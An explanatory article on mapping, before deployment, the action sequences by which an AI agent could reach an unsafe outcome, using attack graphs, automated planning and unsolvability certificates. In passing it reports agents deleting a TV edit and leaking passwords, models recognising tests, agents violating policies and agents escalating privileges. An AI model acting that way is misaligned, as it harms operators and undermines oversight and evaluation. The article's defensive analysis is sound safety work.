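# Listing the routes an AI agent could take to an unsafe outcome before it is deployed

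## What is a route to an unsafe outcome, and why list them before deployment?

A route to an unsafe outcome is a sequence of actions that takes an AI agent from its starting situation to a result its operators have ruled out in advance, such as a stranger receiving a confidential file. Operators can try to list and close every such route before they give the agent tools and permissions. Computer security has used attack graphs for a similar purpose since the 1990s. These graphs show the sequences of steps an intruder could take through a network. Automated planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, provides programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The inventors of both techniques designed them for systems far more predictable than a language model with access to tools such as email.

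Looking for these routes early matters because an agent's mistakes can be permanent. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season, which had taken months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords, with no intruder involved. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists deleted data, leaked information and misdirected payments among the agent actions that nobody can undo.

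### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI system that acts in repeated steps by calling tools and reading the results. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such systems, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a loop in which the system plans, selects a tool, executes the call, updates its picture of the situation and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds other criteria to its definition, including making plans and "little to no human oversight", but the loop is what matters for tracing routes.

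The *environment* is everything the agent can read or affect, including files, accounts, databases, payment and mail services, other agents, and people. It is easy to define it too narrowly, for example by leaving out a colleague who receives the agent's email and acts on it.

A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, as a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. An *unsafe outcome* is a state, fixed in advance, that the agent must never reach. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes computer networks with the same elements and lets whoever applies the method define "unsafe". In one of its examples, it means that an intruder has administrator rights on a particular machine. The paper's models can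 also include events that aren't part of an attack, such as a broken link or a user's error. A description of an agent's environment must allow for such events too, as the example of the missing configuration file suggests.

Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *U* the set of unsafe states. A *route* is a sequence of actions that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, where each action's preconditions hold in the state before it, its effects hold in the state after it, and *s*ₙ lies in *U*. A *map of routes* is a graph or list meant to contain every route in a described environment.

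*Scenario Graphs Applied to Security* (Wing, 2003) gives algorithms that are guaranteed to be exhaustive, meaning that they find every way the *model* of a system can break a stated rule. A map is *complete* only if it includes every route that exists in reality, so an exhaustive search still produces an incomplete map if the model describes the system badly.

### An office assistant with four actions

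Suppose an office assistant can do four things.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read a confidential file | none | file read |
| Look up an outside address | none | address known |
| Write a draft containing the file's text | file read | draft written |
| Send the draft to the address | draft written and address known | text sent |

Four true-or-false facts record which of these the assistant has done, so there are 2⁴ = 16 conceivable states. All four are false at the start, and the unsafe outcome is that the text has been sent.

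Most of the sixteen can never occur. Four of them contain a draft of a file that nobody has read. In another five the text has gone out without a draft, without an address, or without either. That leaves seven reachable states:

| Facts that are true | Actions that would change the state |
|---|---|
| none | read, look up |
| file read | look up, draft |
| address known | read |
| file read, address known | draft |
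| file read, draft written | look up |
| file read, address known, draft written | send |
| all four | none |

Only the last is unsafe. To count the routes, note that reading must come before drafting and drafting before sending, while the look-up can go anywhere ahead of the sending. It therefore has three possible places: before the reading, between the reading and the drafting, or after the drafting. Of the 24 ways to put four actions in order, these three are the ones the environment allows. (Reading the file twice changes no fact, so repeated actions add nothing new.)

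None of the four actions looks alarming on its own, and an assistant that could do none of them would be of little use in an office. The danger comes from combining all four, so removing any one of them leaves no route to the unsafe outcome. Without the look-up, for instance, the assistant can reach only three states, all of them harmless.

But suppose the confidential file contains a customer's email address. Reading it then makes two facts true, and the assistant can read, draft and send without a look-up. Searching the original table would still lead us to conclude that removing the look-up is enough. The search can't reveal this mistake because it is in the table itself.

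### Testing the agent and mapping its environment

People usually check whether an agent is safe by running it and watching what it does. Each run produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of model outputs and environment responses. A person, or often another model, then judges whether the trajectory was acceptable.

Test runs can easily miss rare behaviour. If the office assistant takes one of its three routes once in a thousand runs, twenty test runs would miss the problem 98 times in 100, and even 300 would miss it about three times in four. An office that used the assistant ten thousand times a year should expect ten leaks in that time. A map includes all three routes even if the assistant has never taken any of them.

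Lin and colleagues criticize common practice for this reason. Evaluators often run an agent once per task with greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next token, or take a handful of random samples. Deployed agents usually sample at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. When Lin and colleagues searched more widely through the possible trajectories of four models, they found unsafe ones on tasks that had looked safe. On the tasks where all four models had behaved safely in the greedy run, the best performer, Llama-3.1 70B, averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every trajectory explored was safe. The models date from 2024 and the benchmark had 72 prompts, so the exact figure should not be generalized. The more lasting finding is that a single run can miss unsafe behavior that many runs reveal.

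The argument is an old one in computing. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can reveal the bugs in a program but can never prove that it has none. Somesh Jha (2008), in *Model Checking and Security*, applied the thought to red teams, the specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf: their work is valuable, in Jha's view, but offers no guarantee that they have explored every possibility. Dijkstra did allow an exception, according to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has only finitely many inputs, one can try them all, and then the absence of bugs really is proved. Mapping exploits the same exception. The office assistant has seven reachable states, and a program can visit every one. (For realistic environments the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts, which is the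 chief obstacle to the whole enterprise.)

Unlike Dijkstra's programs, some models now recognise when they are being tested. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation that examined Claude 4.6 for its developer Anthropic, saw so much of this in the model's reasoning that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment. People can map the environment without running the agent, so the map does not depend on how the agent behaves during testing.

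Maps should not replace tests. Bengio and colleagues caution in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before deployment cannot anticipate all future failures, and a map also misses failures that depend on a fact nobody wrote down. A test can catch some of these because it runs against real software, including any undocumented behaviour. A test run of the office assistant might well turn up the address inside the file.

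Testers can also learn more from the same number of runs by recording the steps as well as the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that had to follow a written policy. The study found policy violations in nearly 40% of the tasks the agents completed successfully, and a score for task completion alone would have missed these violations.

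### Permitted, able, likely

The office assistant's three routes describe what its environment permits. Whether this agent can follow a route and how likely it is to do so are separate questions. People often confuse these three questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes them, noting that proof a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or whether its deployment permits the consequences.

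What the environment permits an agent to do depends on the agent's tools and the permissions attached to them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls tools and other resources "affordances" and treats permissions separately. To post on a social media site, for example, an agent needs both a way to open the site and permission to post there.

A written instruction does neither. If the assistant's prompt tells it never to send confidential text, the mail server will still deliver any that it sends, so all three routes remain. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI wrote in its preliminary report of July 2026, which Rudaw covered, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions."

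Permissions can also change while the agent works. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that can raise its own privileges because it can create cloud accounts and manage credentials. A map for such an agent will miss routes unless its state includes permissions as facts that actions can change.

Ability concerns the agent itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out one philosophical account, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A weak model might fail to send the confidential draft because it cannot format the call to the mail tool. That is a poor kind of safety, and it can distort measurements. Lin and colleagues count malformed tool calls as safe because the calls never reach the environment. This is reasonable, but they acknowledge that it may make weaker models look safer than they are.

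*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "capability" for features of the whole deployed system, such as executing code or altering an agent's permissions. The word is easy to misread because this meaning is quite different from what a model could do if it tried.

Likelihood depends on the agent's tendencies, which researchers call propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) measured tendencies such as risk aversion in six families of language models and found that ability and tendency together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. The study used simple, purpose-built multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from the work of an agent with a mail server, but its result supports measuring ability and tendency separately.

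An agent's tendencies can also change while its abilities stay the same. Current safety training may do little more than suppress dangerous outputs, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points to evidence that a little further training can make the underlying capabilities visible again.

An accident of this kind requires a route, an agent able to follow it, and an occasion on which it does. The most useful place to start is with what the environment permits, because the accident cannot happen without a route. If an accurate description of the environment shows no route, operators can switch to a stronger or worse-behaved model and still be safe, provided the new model brings no new actions with it. Stix and colleagues concentrate on tools and permissions because experts do not yet agree on which abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.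 They advise decision-makers to consider every action a tool could enable, along with its bad consequences, which amounts to mapping the routes by hand.

Listing routes produces too many warnings, because almost any useful assistant will have some route to some bad outcome. The operator cannot tell from the list alone which routes the agent would ever take.

### Where the three techniques come from

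Attack graphs grew out of safety engineering, where engineers had long used fault trees to break an accident down into its possible causes. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer trace the first graphical model of attacks to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss adapted from this tradition in 1991. Phillips and Swiler proposed a graph-based analysis of whole networks in 1998. Red teams were drawing such graphs by hand, a method that Sheyner, Haines and colleagues judged impractical beyond a hundred nodes in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002). They automated the work with model checking, which exhaustively tests whether a formal model can break a stated rule. Researchers have since begun to apply attack graphs to AI agents, as in *ATAG* (2025).

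Planning began with robots. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planner they developed for a mobile robot called Shakey. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. STRIPS described each action by what had to be true beforehand and which facts the action would add or delete, which is essentially the format of the office assistant's table. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues created PDDL, now the standard language for stating planning problems, for the first international planning competition. A security analyst can enter an unsafe outcome as the planner's goal and, unlike a robot's owner, hope that the planner fails to reach it. *SPEAR* (2025), for example, applies planning to attack graphs.

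A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this a legal duty in the early 1990s. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how a developer might make a safety case for an advanced AI system. A map of routes could serve as evidence in such a case for the narrow but valuable claim that a given environment leaves an agent no way to reach a given outcome.

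## How do attack graphs set out the routes through a computer network?

A flaw in a company's public web server may do little harm by itself, but an intruder who takes over that server can often reach machines that the firewall hides from outsiders. Scanning programs list the flaws on each machine separately, so analysts use attack graphs to work out how an intruder could combine them.

Attack graphs became popular in the early 2000s, according to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023). Hand-drawn ones could fill a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, by Sheyner and Wing, reproduces an example from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Wing notes that people who draw such graphs by hand may repeat a path, include steps that lead nowhere or leave attacks out. Omissions matter most, because nobody will think to close a route that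 is missing from the drawing.

In 1998 Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed using a program to find the routes. The program needs a database of common attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker, according to Swiler's *A graph-based network-vulnerability analysis system*. The program matches the attack steps to the network and joins them into routes. If each step also has a probability of success or an estimate of the effort required, an analyst can identify the easiest routes for an attacker. A later version of the tool searched forwards from the starting state. Jha and colleagues preferred to search backwards from the intruder's goal, because that search never examines flaws irrelevant to the goal.

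### Every counterexample instead of one

In their 2002 method, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues treated an attack as a violation of a safety rule. A safety rule requires that something bad never happens, for instance that an intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine. Engineers had used model checkers since the 1980s to test circuit designs and communication protocols against such rules. When a rule fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. If the model describes a network and the rule forbids the intruder's goal, the counterexample is an attack.

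Ritchey and Ammann had already used an ordinary model checker in this way, but it gave them only one attack at a time. That is enough for an engineer who can fix each fault and rerun the check until the rule holds. Sheyner (2004), in *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs*, argues that network administrators, by contrast, can't repair everything, so they need to see all the attacks before they decide which to prevent. The 2002 team therefore modified the model checker NuSMV to return every counterexample, joined in one graph.

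Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint the algorithm. Its inputs are a set of states, the starting states, a transition relation *R* and a safety rule. *R* contains the pair (*s*, *s*′) whenever a single action leads from state *s* to state *s*′. The rule has the form AG(¬unsafe), where A means "on every path" and G means "at every moment". The program then does the following:

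1. It finds every state that the system can reach from a starting state.
2. Among these, it finds every state from which some sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. It begins with the unsafe states themselves, adds the states one action before them, then the states one action before those, and stops when a pass adds nothing new. Call the resulting set *P*.
3. It keeps only the transitions that begin and end in *P*, which gives *R* ∩ (*P* × *P*).
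4. It marks the starting states and the unsafe states in *P* and returns the graph.

An empty graph means that the rule holds in the model.

For the office assistant, step 1 finds the seven reachable states. Step 2 works back from the state in which the text has gone out and adds the other six, so it keeps all seven. If the assistant could also permanently close its mail account, it could reach six more states, in which the account is closed and the text is still inside the company. Step 2 would leave these out because the assistant can never send the text from them, whereas a plain list of reachable states would include them.

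The 2002 team proved that the graph is exhaustive and also succinct, meaning that every state and transition in it contributes to some violation.

NuSMV represents sets of states as compact logical formulas instead of examining states one by one. Sheyner later switched to a program that visits states individually, because his network models had many variables but few reachable states. This program can also check rules about things that must happen, such as "every cheque deposited at a branch eventually clears". It turns the opposite of the rule into a second model, combines this with the model of the system, and keeps the behaviour that both models allow.

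### Sheyner's example network

The network in Sheyner's thesis has a public web server and, behind another firewall, a Windows machine and a Linux machine. The intruder starts from a computer outside the network and wants administrator rights on the Linux machine, which holds a database. The model describes each machine with five true-or-false values that show which vulnerable software it has. It also records which machines can contact which others, whether the intruder has scanned the network, and what rights the intruder has on each machine (none, user or administrator).

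The intruder can take five actions, each with preconditions and effects. To attack the web server, for example, the intruder needs at least a user's rights on some machine that can contact the server, and the server must be running a vulnerable program. The attack gives the intruder administrator rights on the server and stops the web service.

The shortest route takes four actions. The intruder takes over the web server, scans the internal network through a badly configured program on the Linux machine, gains a user's rights there through a flaw in a chat program, and then gains an administrator's rights. An intrusion detection system would detect the attack on the chat program because it monitors the connection between the web server and the Linux machine. It doesn't monitor the connection between the Windows and Linux machines, so an intruder who also takes over the Windows machine and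 attacks the chat program from there reaches the goal in five actions without raising an alarm.

Sheyner then added an employee's home computer and some new actions, which produced a graph of 362 states. Removing one of the two ways to steal the employee's login details reduced it to 213 states, and removing one further flaw reduced it to 66, but the intruder still had a way in. Removing only the scan emptied the graph, leaving the intruder no route. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of how safe a network is.

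The result about the scan depends on a rule that the intruder must scan before exploiting the chat program. The rule reflects the fact that intruders usually find such obscure software only by scanning. But an intruder who guessed that the program was there, or a former employee who knew, could skip the scan, so preventing it would not stop them. Sheyner and Wing mention another simplification, which was to disable each action once the intruder had achieved that action's main purpose by other means. This made the graphs smaller but ruled out using an action for its side effects, such as stopping the web service.

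Sheyner and Wing also tried the tool on a small test network, using a Lockheed Martin system that collects configuration data from the machines. The first graph had 19 nodes, 28 edges and 20 routes to the machine they wanted to protect. Many of these routes used the chat program, so they added a firewall rule to block outside traffic to it. This left 7 nodes, 6 edges and 2 routes, both of which began with the web server. A second rule, which stopped the web server from contacting the chat program, left the graph empty, so they had protected the machine without switching off any service.

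### Logical attack graphs

A state graph quickly becomes too large to read. When Jha and colleagues expanded a two-machine example, adding two machines and four attacks among other changes, their graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Each node described the whole network, and many routes differed only in the order of unrelated steps.

In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) instead made each node a single statement, such as "the attacker can run programs on the web server". They say that a state graph shows how an attack can happen, while their *logical attack graph* shows why. They built it with MulVAL, an open-source tool that applies if-then rules to facts.

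The facts describe which services each machine runs, which services have known flaws, and which machines can contact which others. Scanning programs can supply most of these facts. The rules describe attack techniques in general terms. Under one rule, an attacker can run programs on a machine as a particular user if the machine runs a service under that user's account, the attacker can reach the service, and the service has a flaw that lets an outsider take control of it. This rule applies to any machine and any service.

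In Ou and colleagues' main example, a company has a web server, a file server and a workstation, and the attacker wants to run programs on the workstation as its administrator. MulVAL applies its rules eight times. In the last column, each number refers to an earlier conclusion, and every other entry is a configuration fact.

| No. | The attacker can … | because … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reach the web server | the attacker is on the internet; the firewall admits web traffic |
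| 2 | run programs on the web server | 1; the server runs a web service; the service has a known flaw |
| 3 | reach a service on the file server | 2; the firewall lets the web server contact that service |
| 4 | run programs on the file server as administrator | 3; the service runs with administrator rights; it has a known flaw |
| 5 | change files on the file server | 4; administrators may write to the shared folder |
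| 5 | change files on the file server | 2; the web server can contact the file-sharing service; the folder's settings let the web server write to it |
| 6 | change files that the workstation uses | 5; the workstation uses that shared folder |
| 7 | run programs on the workstation as administrator | 6 |

Conclusion 5 appears twice because the attacker has two ways to reach it. Repairing the flaw on the file server would block only one of them. Both depend on conclusion 2, so repairing the flaw on the web server would block the whole attack. In the last rule, MulVAL assumes that somebody at the workstation will run a harmful program that the attacker has planted in the folder.

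Each time MulVAL applies a rule, it adds a line to the derivation trace giving the rule, the conclusion and the facts used. A second program turns the trace into a graph with two kinds of node. A *fact node* is a statement about the configuration or about what the attacker can do. A *derivation node* is one application of a rule. The program creates a derivation node for each line of the trace and links it to its conclusion and to the facts it used. A fact that appears in several lines gets only one node. The table becomes a graph with 8 derivation nodes and 18 fact nodes, of which 7 are conclusions and 11 are configuration facts.

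A derivation node requires all the facts below it, while a conclusion requires only one of the derivation nodes below it. A reader can therefore trace the attacker's goal back through its dependencies until only configuration facts remain, which are the things an administrator can change.

Sometimes the reasoning is circular. For example, an attacker who controls a machine can change its files, and an attacker who can change its files may be able to take control of it. MulVAL stores the conclusions it has already reached, so it doesn't run for ever, but both steps may appear in the trace. The graph then contains a loop in which each fact seems to justify the other. Ou and colleagues worked out how to find these useless links but left implementing the method for later.

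The rules can only add to what an attacker can do, an assumption known as monotonicity, which has drawbacks. MulVAL finds only attacks that someone has written a rule for. The original rules covered a limited range of attacks, and researchers have been adding to them since. In *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) found 938 academic publications that mention MulVAL, of which 38 added rules to it.

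### The office assistant drawn both ways

In the office assistant's state graph, F means the assistant has read the file, A means it knows the address, D means it has written the draft, and S means it has sent the text.

```
   (A) ----read----> (F A) ----draft----> (F A D) ----send----> (F A D S)
    ^                  ^                     ^                   unsafe
 look up            look up               look up
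    |                  |                     |
   ( ) -----read----> (F) -----draft-----> (F D)
```

The graph has seven states and eight transitions. The assistant starts at the bottom left, and each of its three routes moves up at a different point.

The logical attack graph has four facts and four actions. The actions, in square brackets, are the derivation nodes.

```
[read] ---> file read ---> [draft] ---> draft written ---+

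+---> [send] ---> text sent
[look up] ---> address known ----------------------------+                  unsafe
```

This graph leaves out the order in which the assistant obtains the draft and the address, so the three routes merge into one explanation.

The state graph is more useful for watching the assistant work. If the assistant has read the file and written the draft, the graph shows that it is two actions away from a leak. The logical graph is better for deciding what to change beforehand, especially if permissions are added as configuration facts. Reading the file would then depend on the fact "the assistant has access to the folder", which the office can make false by removing that access.

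### The smallest set of measures that cuts every route

An analyst can easily test a proposed set of security measures on a finished graph by deleting every transition the measures prevent and checking whether the intruder can still reach the goal. Finding the smallest set of measures that keeps the intruder from the goal is much harder.

Jha and colleagues first list the set of actions that each route uses. Blocking every route requires removing at least one action from each set. They proved that finding the smallest group of actions to remove is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. This problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

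Suppose the office assistant can also post its draft on a public web page. Routes that end in an email use the actions {read, look up, draft, send}, and the route through the web page uses {read, draft, post}. Both sets include reading and drafting, so removing either of those actions blocks every route. If the office keeps both, it would have to remove at least two other actions, such as looking up and posting.

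For larger graphs, Jha and colleagues use a greedy method. It removes the action that belongs to the most sets, deletes the routes this blocks, and repeats until no routes are left. The result may not be the smallest possible, but if no action belongs to more than *d* sets, it is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d* times as large as the smallest. For *d* = 1,000, that limit is about seven and a half times.

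The smallest set of *actions* may also be the wrong thing to look for. An office assistant that can't read files or write drafts is useless, and an administrator can only choose among the measures that exist. Jha and colleagues proposed finding a small set of actions first, then looking for measures that prevent them. Sheyner identified a flaw in this approach in his thesis. The method might choose reading, which the office has no acceptable way to prevent, and miss that two available measures, one against look-ups and one against posting, would together block every route. Sheyner therefore applied the greedy method directly to the measures. His version still counts all measures equally, however much each one costs or disrupts people's work.

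### The intruder's chance of success

Some routes are much more likely to work than others. Jha and colleagues account for this by treating the graph as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which chance determines some steps and a decision-maker, here the intruder, chooses the others. Analysts add probabilities to the graph where they know how likely each outcome is. Where they don't, as with a new kind of attack, they assume that the intruder makes the best possible choice.

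Let *V*(*s*) be the intruder's best chance of success from state *s*. It is 1 in any state where the intruder has already succeeded. In the other states,

- *V*(*s*) = max *V*(*s*′) over the possible next states *s*′, if the intruder chooses;
- *V*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s* → *s*′) · *V*(*s*′), if chance decides.

The program recalculates these values until they stop changing. Some outcomes take the intruder off the graph, so the model has an extra state for them from which the intruder cannot succeed.

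Jha and colleagues tried this on their two-machine network. The intruder wanted administrator rights on the second machine, which held a database, without setting off an alarm. Each attack monitored by the intrusion detection system had some chance of going unnoticed. The intruder's best plan was to break into the first machine, with a 0.2 chance of going unnoticed, and attack the second from there. The system did not monitor the connection between the two machines, so the chance of the whole plan going unnoticed was also 0.2.

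They then compared two improvements:

| Monitoring | Intruder's best chance | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.2 | break into the first machine (0.2); the rest is unwatched |
| Also watch the connection between the machines | 0.025 | set up a login on the second machine from outside (0.5) and use it (0.05) |
| Also watch the second machine itself | 0.16 | break into the first machine (0.2) and gain administrator rights on the second (0.8) |

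Watching the connection is far more effective. It also changes the intruder's best plan to attacking the second machine directly. An analyst who looked only at the original route would have calculated 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 and made the network seem five times safer than it was.

Jha and colleagues made up the probabilities to show how the method works, so the ranking applies only to their example. With other numbers, watching the second machine could have been the better choice. The figures measure the chance that an attack goes unnoticed, so even when that chance is 0.025, a detected attack could still succeed if nobody responds to the alarm in time.

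## How does automated planning find a route, or show that none exists?

A robot needs only one way to reach its goal, so researchers in automated planning spent decades writing programs that quickly find a single sequence of actions. The same programs can search for an intruder's route through a network, or an AI agent's route to a leak. Proving that no route exists is harder, and planning researchers gave it little attention until about ten years ago.

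The simplest kind of planning is *classical planning*, in which every action has one certain result and the planner knows the whole starting state. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, define a classical planning task by a finite set of facts *V*, a finite set of actions *A*, a starting state *I* and a goal *G*. They write a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a set that it makes false, del(*a*). The planner can apply *a* in state *s* if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*). The next state is then

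*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is *s* without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that starts in *I* and ends in a state containing every fact in *G*. If *G* describes an unsafe outcome, every plan is a route.

### The office assistant in PDDL

A description in PDDL has two parts, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Sands to Mansions*, explain. The *domain file* defines the possible facts and actions, and the *problem file* gives the starting state and the goal. An analyst can therefore write one domain file and use it to test for many different unsafe outcomes. The office assistant's domain file is short:

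```
(define (domain office)
  (:predicates (file-read) (address-known)
               (draft-written) (text-sent))
  (:action read
    :parameters ()
    :effect (file-read))
  (:action look-up
    :parameters ()
    :effect (address-known))
  (:action draft
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (file-read)
    :effect (draft-written))
  (:action send
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (draft-written) (address-known))
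    :effect (text-sent)))
```

The problem file makes the leak the goal:

```
(define (problem leak)
  (:domain office)
  (:init)
  (:goal (text-sent)))
```

The list after `:init` is empty because all four facts are false at the start, and PDDL treats any fact missing from that list as false. This saves a lot of typing, but a fact the analyst forgot to list also counts as false.

The parameters are empty too, because this office has one file and one address. In a realistic domain, the analyst would write the sending action once, with variables for the draft and the address. With 200 drafts and 50 addresses, that one entry would cover 10,000 separate actions.

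To decide which state to explore next, most planners use a *heuristic*, an estimate of how much work remains before the goal. A common way to get one is to pretend that actions never make anything false and solve that easier problem instead. None of the office assistant's actions makes anything false, so here the easier problem is the same as the real one and a planner that solves it exactly gets a perfect estimate. It might return this plan:

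| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | none | 4 |
| 1 | read | file read | 3 |
| 2 | look up | file read, address known | 2 |
| 3 | draft | file read, address known, draft written | 1 |
| 4 | send | all four | 0 |

A different planner might put the look-up first or third, which gives the other two routes.

### Taking away the look-up

If we delete the look-up from the domain file and rerun the planner, it finds no plan, because sending requires the address and no remaining action supplies it.

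Anyone can check this by hand. In a realistic problem, though, "no plan" is a one-line answer from a complicated program that might contain a bug. We can check a plan by working through its steps, but there are no steps to work through when the planner reports that no plan exists. Eriksson and colleagues therefore have the planner produce an *inductive certificate*, which a separate and simpler program can check. The certificate is a set of states *S* with three properties:

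1. *S* contains the starting state.
2. *S* contains no goal state.
3. No action leads from a state inside *S* to a state outside it.

No sequence of actions that begins in *S* can leave it, so none reaches the goal. One example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Once a box is against an outer wall, the player can slide it along the wall but can never move it away. If the box's target is not along that wall, the puzzle has no solution.

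For the office assistant, let *S* be every state in which "address known" and "text sent" are both false. The starting state belongs to *S*, and no goal state does. Reading and drafting change neither fact, and the assistant can't send anything while the address is unknown, so no action leads out of *S*. All three properties therefore hold. The proof works even though one of the four states in *S*, which contains a draft of a file that nobody has read, can never occur. The checker has little to do because it goes through the actions one at a time and there are only three.

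The checker uses the same domain file as the planner, so it can't detect a missing fact, such as that the confidential file contains the customer's address. But once somebody corrects the effects of reading in the domain file, the old certificate fails the third test, because reading now leads out of *S*. The office can therefore keep its certificates and recheck them whenever the description changes.

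### One plan, many plans or none

One plan is enough to show that an environment is unsafe, but an operator who wants to fix it will usually want to see more. *Top-k planning* finds the *k* plans that rank best on a chosen measure, such as fewest actions. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) points out that a task can have infinitely many plans, because a plan may return to the same state any number of times. For example, the office assistant could read the file repeatedly before sending it.

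*Behaviour Planning* (2024) describes how some planners produce several plans: they find a plan, rewrite the task to forbid that plan, and search again. The results can be repetitive. For example, the office assistant's top three plans contain the same four actions in different orders. *Diverse planning* looks for plans that differ in some chosen respect, such as the actions they use. If the assistant could also post its draft on a public web page, a diverse planner that compares actions would return one plan that uses email and one that uses the web page, which is more useful than three versions of the email plan.

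Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) tested several programs on 1,094 standard planning tasks, with half an hour for each. Plans for each task could be up to one and a half times a length already known to be enough. The best program that lists plans one by one finished 112 tasks, while the paper's own method, which counts plans without listing them, finished 170. Some tasks had more than 10²¹ plans, which would take over 30,000 years to list at a billion plans a second.

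Speck and colleagues' method can also identify the actions that occur in every plan, such as reading and drafting in the office with the web page. But it covers only plans up to a chosen length, and a longer plan might reach the unsafe outcome without one of these actions. An operator who removes such an action should run the planner again with no limit on length.

A claim of safety needs proof that no plan exists. Neither a long list of blocked plans nor a planner's failure to find a plan within an hour proves this. At the first international competition for detecting unsolvable tasks, in 2016, the organisers had no general way to check an answer of "no plan". According to *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017), by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, the organisers discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole group of tasks if it wrongly called one of them unsolvable.

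Certificates make this kind of trust unnecessary, although they are expensive. Eriksson and colleagues added them to a well-known planner, Fast Downward, and tried it with two heuristics:

| | First heuristic | Second heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks found to have no plan | 212 | 223 |
| Certificates written | 136 | 191 |
| Certificates confirmed by the checker | 123 | 155 |

The checker found no false certificates, but 42% of the "no plan" answers with the first heuristic and 30% with the second remained unconfirmed because the planner or the checker ran out of time or memory. This happened even though the checker had four hours for each certificate, compared with the planner's 30 minutes for each task.

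Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a certificate can be exponentially longer than the description of the task. Their system handles actions that take time and can overlap, which would matter for an assistant whose access to a folder expires after an hour. It translates the planning task into a form that an existing model checker can search, then checks the model checker's certificate. They proved the translation correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, and the certificate checker has a similar proof, so a bug in the model checker can't produce a false certificate that passes the check.

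An operator may often be unable to remove every route and have to settle for a weaker guarantee. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates that no plan costs less than a given amount. Suppose the office assigns a cost of 1 to each action that needs a person's approval and 0 to everything else. A certificate that no plan costs less than 2 would then prove that the assistant can't leak the text without at least two approvals.

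### Planners as security tools

*Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning* (Harp, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) describes using a planner to study malicious insiders, employees who attack their own company's systems. The planning domain had 56 actions and 124 kinds of fact, and it covered rooms, locks, keys and co-workers as well as computers. Too little detail in the domain led to obvious plans to take over the server and read the document, while too much filled the plans with individual network messages.

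Harp and colleagues' test company had four computers, a firewall, an administrator, an ordinary user and an insider who wanted a secret document. Each time the planner found a plan, they made the smallest change that would block it and ran the planner again, until it found no more. Each run took five seconds or less. They compare this with the two hours that Sheyner and colleagues' model checker needed for a small network, but the comparison favours the planner, because it returned only one attack per run while the model checker returned all of them at once.

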